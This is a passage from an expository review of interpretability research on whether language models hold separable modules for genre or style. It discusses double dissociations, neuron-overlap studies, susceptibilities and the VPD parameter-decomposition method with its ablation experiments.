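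Selecting extreme cases can also create an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes this happening in a network with a single mechanism and attributes it to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose someone removes 1,000 random sets of weights and records how much more each removal harms letters than recipes. If these differences follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the extremes will be about 16 points in each direction. If only those two cases are reported, they look like a letter module and a recipe module. Retesting them on new prompts won't show whether they are modules, because the differences may be real even if the network has a single mechanism. To count as evidence of modules, the located sets must have effects well outside the range that random sets of the same kind produce.

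### What the undamaged parts do

Researchers who draw inferences from damage usually assume that the remaining parts go on working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably false in general. She reinterprets selective impairments in knowledge of living things, in moving visual attention away from a location, and in consciously recognising faces. She argues that in each case a graded, distributed and interactive system gives a more plausible account of the normal mind.

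Farah's critics accept parts of this. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues that one can give up locality without adopting distributed representations, and that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on it. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (1997), Goel, Nichelli and Grafman ask how Farah's computational models violate it. Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on the early simulations, concludes more generally that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure, so researchers need to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

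Locality fails in a transformer because removing weights in layer 5 changes the input to every later layer. Later layers sometimes counteract the damage, an effect known as self-repair, which would make a module look less important than it is. They may also respond badly to input unlike any they received in training, which would make the module look more important than it is. An experimenter can separate the direct effect of the removal from the later layers' responses by recording those layers' outputs in the intact model and holding them at the same values after the removal. If letters disappear only when the later layers' outputs can change, the removed weights may not produce letters themselves.

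### Neurons shared between tasks

The most extensive recent test looked for modules that correspond to kinds of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Eight tasks concerned language, 20 formal reasoning, nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning, but none concerned style or genre.

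Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every MLP neuron $i$, they computed

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the change in the prompt and its response affects the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

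They compared lists using the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists that each contain a fraction $p$ of $N$ neurons share about $p^2N$, so their expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p} = \frac{0.001}{1.999} \approx 0.0005.$$

In a model with two million neurons, two random lists of 2,000 would share about two neurons. Tasks in the same domain shared roughly 460 on average (an overlap of 12.9%), and tasks in different domains shared roughly 120 (3.0%). Even tasks in different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as random lists would.

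The random baseline is too easy to beat because important neurons are not spread evenly over the network. Most of the listed neurons were in the middle and late layers. If every task drew its list at random from the same 1.7% of neurons, the expected overlap would be 3.0%. The figure for different domains is therefore a more useful baseline, and the evidence for grouping is the difference between 12.9% and 3.0%. Han and colleagues tested this difference by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times, and got $p < 0.0001$. The random baseline also depends on the cutoff, and would be about 2.6% for lists of the top 5% of neurons.

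The 12.9% overlap between tasks would be easier to interpret if we knew how much two lists for the same task overlap when each uses a different half of its prompts. If that overlap were only 15%, the tasks would share nearly everything the method can detect. If it were 80%, most of each task's neurons would be specific to that task.

Han and colleagues then ran the model on one task while changing the neurons they had found for another task. They replaced each neuron's activity with its value on the alternative prompt and measured the average drop in accuracy.

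| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The case for a social reasoning module is weaker, because changing the neurons for one social task left most of the performance on the others intact. The change replaced each neuron's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, which has no effect on a neuron that is equally active on both, even if every task needs it. However, setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity gave similar results, so the choice of replacement does not seem to explain the pattern.

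Shared formats may explain some of the overlap within domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two labelled examples followed by a case to label. Neurons that help the model choose between the labels would be useful in all seven, even if they have nothing to do with physics. These seven tasks account for 21 of the 36 pairs in the physical domain, so one could check whether the overlap remains without those pairs. Han and colleagues did check that similarity of meaning between prompts doesn't account for the results. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, language separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

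The method could not have found style neurons in these tasks, because the paired prompts had the same format. A neuron that responds only to format would be equally active for both prompts and score zero. To adapt the method to genre, a researcher could pair a prompt that asks for a letter with one that asks for a story about the same facts. But Han and colleagues measured importance only at the last token before the answer, which in the adapted version would mainly find neurons that favour "Dear" as the first word. The adapted method would therefore have to measure importance at many positions in the text.

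### Groups of larger components

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied larger parts of Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna and found much less specialisation. Their "modules" are components of the architecture. They measured how pruning these components affected performance on multiple-choice datasets and linked each dataset to the cognitive skills it requires. They then built a network in which components that mattered for similar skills were close together, and used an algorithm to group the components into communities.

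The communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but these groupings did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. When Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the community associated with a dataset's skills, its weights changed more than those of a random set of components of the same size. Fine-tuning that community gave no clear advantage in accuracy, however, and fine-tuning all the components worked best.

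This is only weak evidence against modules because, as with edits to style, the best place to train a skill may not be the place the model normally uses for it. The study also measured similarity of function rather than strength of connection, so its communities are not structural modules. Its result doesn't necessarily conflict with the neuron study, in which Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains in the same layers, with little overlap between them. A large component would contain neurons for each domain, so it would look like a mixture even if every neuron in it were specialised.

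### Sparse training and changes of coordinates

Whether weights form modules may depend on how the network was trained. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute five functions of two numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. They added a penalty proportional to

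$$\sum_j |w_j|^{\gamma}$$

to the training loss, usually with $\gamma = 1$, which pushes many weights towards zero.

After training, they silenced each weight in turn and recorded the effect on each function. For each function, they kept roughly the top quarter of the weights in every matrix and silenced the rest. The remaining subnetwork mostly preserved its own function and did worse on the others. Accuracy is measured per binary digit, so a subnetwork that only guesses may still get about half right, which limits how far scores can fall.

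Shi and colleagues also computed a modularity score that rises as each weight's importance concentrates on one function. In the deepest of the three layers, the median was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong penalty. The first layer remained mostly shared between functions. A penalty with $\gamma = 2$, which shrinks weights without setting many to zero, produced larger and less specialised subnetworks. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which resembles this second penalty, so the results give little reason to expect such clearly separated modules in these models.

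The five functions also had separate blocks of outputs, so weights near the end of the network could specialise simply because they fed only one block. A language model has no separate outputs for letters and recipes, because every genre uses the same vocabulary. Shi and colleagues found similar selectivity in a tiny transformer, but that model learned the same five functions.

Saha and colleagues look for modules among directions in a network's activity. They apply a matrix $Q$ to a layer's activity and test for modules at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, $Q$ only reorders neurons, so each function needs its own neurons. The next level allows rotations, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map that distorts the space no more than a set limit.

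They tried this on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. Two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have little in common. In networks with one type of neuron, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and an index of double dissociation was 0.59 for neurons and 0.73 for rotated directions. In networks with another type, only 30% specialised, and the index was 0.00 for neurons, 0.37 for rotated directions and 0.47 for directions from a general linear map. Zeroing the right directions impaired one task and largely spared the other, but no group of neurons had this effect when zeroed.

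Their results on style are less direct. In vision models, they trained $Q$ to separate an image's content from its style, meaning its texture, palette and artistic rendering. In language models, they separated a sentence's meaning from its grammatical template, which is close to sentence form and so to style in the broad sense. According to the abstract, both pairs dissociate under ablation, but in the methods section they evaluate these models by retrieval. They check whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one set of directions share its template, and whether those in the other set share its meaning.

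Retrieval, like a probe, shows what information is available but not whether the model uses the two kinds separately. One could test this by removing the template directions while the model writes and checking whether its sentences become less varied in form but keep their meaning. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much separation the method finds without any learned organisation.

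### Susceptibilities

A different approach changes the data instead of the model. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how each part of a model would respond if its training data shifted slightly towards, say, source code or legal text. They estimate this without retraining:

1. Define a mixture $q_h = (1-h)q + hq'$, where $q$ is the ordinary data, $q'$ contains only the chosen kind of text, and $h$ is small.
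2. Sample many weight settings close to the trained one, favouring those that still predict ordinary text well.
3. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, measure $\phi_C$, the rise in loss on ordinary text when only the weights in $C$ change.
4. Compare $\phi_C$ with $\Delta L$, the loss on the chosen text minus the loss on ordinary text.

The sampling gives each setting $w$ a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$ times a factor that keeps it near the trained weights. Here $L$ is the loss, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses. Shifting the data by $h$ multiplies this probability by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, so settings that predict the chosen text badly become rarer. The average of $\phi_C$ then changes at the rate

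$$\frac{\partial \langle\phi_C\rangle}{\partial h} = -n\beta\left(\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi_C\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\right),$$

where angle brackets denote averages over the samples. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi_C = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L).$$

The same calculation works for a single token in its context. Once the head's average is subtracted, a negative value means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

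Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with three million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads. They looked for the main patterns in the heads' responses to tokens from different kinds of text. The strongest pattern was nearly the same in every head and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of a known circuit from all the others. That circuit continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The same separation appeared in all four models they trained.

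So the method can recover a functional group, even from a small part of the variance. But the groups reflected word boundaries, repetition and brackets rather than genres. A head might respond strongly to a shift towards code simply because code contains more brackets.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, including code and legal documents, and removed the response common to all heads. They then used conductance to find 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses. Some clusters depend on the kind of text as well as the token. For example, full stops that end sentences in mathematics form a different cluster from those in general prose.

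These clusters contain tokens in context, not weights. Each token has a profile of responses across all the heads, so a cluster could involve every head in the model. But the full stops suggest that a researcher could look for genre by comparing the same common tokens in letters, recipes, news reports and legal text. If one group of heads responded to many different tokens when they appeared in letters, vocabulary could not be the whole explanation. The researcher would then need to run the removal tests on those heads, since a susceptibility measures only how a component responds to small changes.

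### Patterns that would support a style module

The forum post on OPT proposes testing directly for a genre module by removing everything except the part that writes code, then giving the model a passage of Shakespeare. If that part is a code module, the model should continue the passage with code. The post acknowledges that one could fake this result by altering the output layer. A small experiment in the post compared the model's internal activity on four Vox articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. Activity was similar across the papers but not very similar across the Vox articles, and the post suggests that shared knowledge may matter more than shared style.

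To separate the effects of genre and topic, a researcher could collect letters, recipes and news reports on the same set of topics and find the important neurons for each combination. If the model has a style module, letters about floods should share more of these neurons with letters about bread than with news reports about floods.

| Test | Style module | Shared system with uneven sensitivity |
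|---|---|---|
| Remove the set found for letters | Letters fail on every topic, and other genres lose no more than with matched random sets | Letters fail first, and other genres follow as the damage increases |
| Remove the set found for recipes | Recipes fail and letters survive | Both decline, at different rates |
| Test dialogue, which also uses "I" and "you" | Dialogue survives the loss of the letter set | Dialogue fails along with letters |
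| Compare important neurons | Overlap is high within a genre, even across topics | Overlap follows topic, vocabulary or format |
| Measure susceptibilities | The same heads respond to letters for many kinds of token | Responses follow the kind of token |
| Measure connections | The set has lower conductance than matched sets | Its conductance is about the same |

The removal tests matter most for a functional module, and low conductance is necessary only for a structural one. Results could also match no single column. If removing a set of neurons or weights impaired both dialogue and letters but not recipes or news reports, the set might be a module for addressing someone, which several genres use. If no set passed, a module could still exist in directions that combine many neurons or weights, and finding it would require splitting the weights into components differently.

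## Splitting weights into components before perturbing them

Most of the tests so far remove or alter weights as the model stores them, individually, in blocks or in sets chosen by a score. Stored weights may be the wrong units to perturb, because one weight can serve several functions and one function can be a pattern across many weights. Removing them may therefore damage several functions at once, even if the model has a separate part for each. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simpler pieces that researchers can perturb instead.

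### Two functions in four weights

Suppose a 2×2 matrix handles letters, which arrive as the input $(1, 1)$, and recipes, which arrive as $(1, -1)$. It is the sum of one part for each:

$$W = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

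Each part has rank 1. The dot product of its row vector with the input scales its column vector, which sets the direction of the output. $A$ gives zero for recipes and $B$ gives zero for letters, so $W$ turns a letter into $(4, 2)$ using only $A$, and a recipe into $(2, 4)$ using only $B$.

All four entries of $W$ mix the two parts, and deleting any entry or set of entries changes both outputs. For example, setting the top left entry to zero changes the output for letters to $(1, 2)$ and the output for recipes to $(-1, 4)$. But subtracting $A$ reduces the output for letters to zero and leaves recipes at $(2, 4)$, and subtracting $B$ does the reverse. Deleting individual weights could not reveal this double dissociation. The size of an entry is also misleading, since the $-1$ at the bottom right is the sum of $1$ from $A$ and $-2$ from $B$.

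Someone who knows only $W$ can split it in infinitely many ways. Singular value decomposition, the standard method, splits this matrix by columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These parts also add up to $W$, but letters and recipes now each need both parts, whereas with $A$ and $B$ each input needs only one. We can't choose between the two splits from $W$ alone, because the difference depends on which inputs the matrix receives.

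### How VPD finds the pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turn this preference for using few parts at a time into a training objective. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), came out in May 2026 from a team led by researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It writes each weight matrix as

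$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent of rank 1 and $\Delta$ is a remainder that keeps the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. This allows for superposition, in which a network packs in more functions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

VPD trains a second network to estimate how necessary each subcomponent is to the model at each token. This estimate, the causal importance $g_c$, ranges from 0 (removing the subcomponent would not change the output) to 1 (the subcomponent is essential to the output). The estimate has to depend on the surrounding text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applied an earlier version of the method, gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A function that received each "bank" in isolation would assign both the same importance,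 although the second matters more for predicting what follows "manager".

To test the estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, using a formula from its predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025):

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays at full strength. One with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength from 0 to 1, and one with $g_c = 0.3$ can take any strength from 0.3 to 1. If the importances are right, the model's output should stay about the same whatever the values of $r_c$. VPD draws some of these values at random and finds others with an adversarial optimiser, which searches for the values that change the output most.

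Removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the logit of "Dear" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes the output a lot. A decomposition could also pass this weaker test just by including a special component for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text. Each special component would work perfectly with all the others off, but fail once some of them were turned back on.

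The full objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The adversarial and random terms measure the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models. The importance term sums $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens, which favours using few subcomponents at a time. The frequency term is larger for one subcomponent that is necessary half the time than for two that are each necessary a quarter of the time, which encourages VPD to separate unrelated functions. The last term keeps the remainder small.

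### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings, which hold more than half of the weights. Changes to embeddings can affect tone, as LM-Steer shows by editing only the output embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. In further runs with half to four times as many available, the number in use stayed roughly constant, so it doesn't simply reflect the limit they set.

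The table gives the loss on new text. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the model runs with only the subcomponents that VPD selects as necessary, its loss rises by 0.23. This means the typical probability it gives the correct next token falls by about a fifth, so the selected subcomponents miss some of what the model does.

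Some subcomponents respond to features of text that are close to genre. One in layer 1 activates on titles and introductions, particularly those of scientific papers, and another activates on markup, HTML and other code. These descriptions are based on the texts that activate each subcomponent, not on the effect of removing it.

Attention heads were poor units for dividing this model, because most of the Q and K subcomponents in layer 1 have weights in every head. One Q subcomponent, necessary on 96.7% of tokens, works with a K subcomponent to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing this Q subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Deleting one head at a time would have made this single function look like several partial ones.

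The prediction of "her" in "The princess lost her crown" shows why the adversary matters. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would make this prediction with all the others off, and found six that raised the probability to 0.895. The six form two plausible pathways, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and another that predicts a pronoun after "lost". But when the adversary switched some of the others back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability was then 0.443 even with the adversary interfering.

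The six subcomponents do better than the whole model partly because the pathways that predict other words are gone. Similarly, a stripped-down model that always writes letters may do so only because it has lost whatever would have made it write something else. The same problem applies to the persona subnetworks that Ye and colleagues extracted. Bushnaq and colleagues think it affects much of the research that looks for subnetworks in this way.

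### Redirecting the emoticon subcomponent

Several subcomponents in the Down matrix of the model's layer 2 respond to the first character of emoticons, which are a mark of informal writing. They respond to the colon in ":)" but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one of these subcomponents, kept the direction $v$ that it reads, and replaced the direction $u$ that it writes with one that strongly favours the token "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

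Unlike a fixed logit bias, the edit has an effect that depends on context, which is evidence that the subcomponent distinguishes emoticon eyes from ordinary punctuation. It is not evidence that the model needs this subcomponent to write emoticons, because the experimenters supplied the new output and at least five other subcomponents respond to the same characters. The edit changes only which face appears, not how often the model uses emoticons.

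For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" after emoticon eyes while leaving other predictions unchanged. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, so the example is favourable. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also mentions the remaining performance gap, but still presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds "real computational machinery".

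The comparison also depends on the subcomponent because both methods had to produce "o" at the tokens where VPD marks this subcomponent as necessary. If the subcomponent misses some kinds of emoticon, the test doesn't count those misses as failures, so it should also use emoticons labeled independently of VPD.

### Removing German with one number

An exploratory hackathon study from August 2026 used the same model and decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The experimenter trained only the multipliers of existing subcomponents, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already does but cannot add anything new. The goal was to raise the loss on German to about 10.83, which is the loss when all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary get equal probability.

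The first version adjusted 16 subcomponents. With little German training text, it damaged English less than rank-1 LoRA adapters did, but the adapters did better as the amount of German grew. Both methods often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. The experimenter then read the automatically generated labels for the 16 subcomponents. Most described foreign text in general, and only the label for a subcomponent in the V matrix of layer 3 mentioned German alone, so the next version trained just that subcomponent's multiplier.

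Training this single number on about four tokens of German text was enough to bring the loss to the target, while English loss rose by less than 0.1, which lowers the typical probability of the correct English token by less than 10%. Rank-1 and rank-4 adapters, with about 55,000 and 221,000 trainable numbers, needed 32 tokens to do the same. The best solutions with one multiplier did little damage to French, Spanish and source code, but they still damaged Italian. A closer look suggested that the subcomponent wasn't specific to German.

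Perhaps the most informative comparison is with a rank-1 adapter trained only on that V matrix. It needed less German text than adapters on all the matrices, but still seriously damaged French, Spanish and Italian. So changing the right matrix was not enough to make the effect selective. However, training penalised damage only to English. Penalising damage to the other languages too would make the comparison fairer.

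The low number of German tokens is also misleading, because VPD had already processed much more German and the labels came from text that activated each subcomponent. The experimenter acknowledges this. The experimenter also chose the single subcomponent after seeing a version with 16 subcomponents fail, so another language would be a better test of the procedure.

The result also doesn't show that the model's knowledge of German is in this subcomponent. In the best solutions the multiplier became negative, so the subcomponent pushed the model's predictions the opposite way. A model that knew no German could still do better than 10.83 by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. Reaching 10.83 therefore requires pushing the model toward wrong predictions, whether or not it also forgets German. VPD estimates that English text doesn't need the subcomponent, but it doesn't test negative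 multipliers, so reversing the subcomponent could still harm predictions on English text. Setting the multiplier to zero, with matched subcomponents as a control, would be a better test.

The language a text is written in is an imperfect stand-in for its style. German and English differ in most of their words, so a few tokens usually identify the language. A letter and a story about the same flood may share nearly all their vocabulary, so a subcomponent that distinguished them would have to respond to subtler cues.

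### What the method assumes

VPD assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network without this property would not be modular and could not be split into separable units. Finding parts that the model uses selectively is therefore partly a result of looking for them, and is weak evidence of modularity by itself. How well those parts reproduce the model is the real evidence. Running VPD on a copy of the model with the entries of each matrix shuffled would give a baseline. If the original has real structure, its reconstruction should be better than the copy's with the same number of subcomponents per token.

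The form of the subcomponents is an assumption too. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is, so they use rank 1 and the frequency term as substitutes. The frequency term could matter for style in particular, because formality affects most tokens in a formal text. VPD may therefore split one mechanism for formality into several narrower ones, such as formal verbs and formal greetings. It doesn't always split frequently used mechanisms, since the subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens are nearly always in use.

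A function that involves several matrices needs several subcomponents, so VPD includes a way of grouping them. It groups subcomponents only if they tend to be necessary at the same token, so it could easily miss the connection between the greeting at the start of a letter and the sign-off at the end.

The list of subcomponents also omits the rule that determines when each one matters. That rule is in the second network, which has roughly 540 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions, or about eight times as many as the model it analyses. The analysed model is about a hundredth the size of Zephyr and its writing is barely coherent, so it is hardly suitable for testing whole letters or stories. Nobody has yet shown that VPD works on a model large enough for such a test.

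Even a successful decomposition may not trace style to a small set of weights, because removing a rank-1 subcomponent normally changes every weight in its matrix. The subcomponent could still be a functional module.

### Interference and the limits of the adversarial test

Even with better units, some connections between them are not meaningful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites the 2.9 million weights of a one-layer model as about 331 million direct connections between interpretable units, such as input and output tokens. These connections all pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream, so they cannot be set independently. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, and it is probably a side effect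 of fitting so many connections into so few dimensions.

Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the helpful connections still outnumbered the model's original weights. Rewriting a model in terms of interpretable units therefore doesn't automatically make it simpler, though the study suggests that better-chosen units might.

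Interference also limits how much robustness one should ask of VPD. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each shift a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards at random. Most of these effects cancel, so the total shift is typically about 1. An adversary that removes all the downward ones leaves a shift of about 50, which would change the output completely even though none of the circuits is useful on that text. To make this harder, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate VPD with an adversary that has to use the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts, so it cannot tailor them to the noise in each one.

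Even with this restriction, the decomposition withstands only a weak attack. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, so the tokens the original would choose typically kept less than half their probability. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, compared with 67.2 when all the decomposed matrices are set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, but they don't know how much would be enough.

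The adversarial test therefore checks only whether the parts that VPD marks as unnecessary for a text are unnecessary in any combination the adversary can find. Passing it would rule out pairs of components that cancel each other out, components invented for individual texts, and explanations that work only when the rest of the model is off. It would not show that a subcomponent's label is right or that the subcomponent serves only one style, so the removal tests on letters, recipes and other genres would still be necessary.

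Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which may be a more practical way to study style. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on letters and another on stories about the same facts, subtract their weights, and decompose the difference. If a few subcomponents accounted for the change from stories to letters on new topics, even under adversarial masks, the researcher could look for similar directions in the original model and remove them. This step matters because fine-tuning may have created a mechanism for switching between the genres that the original model didn't have.
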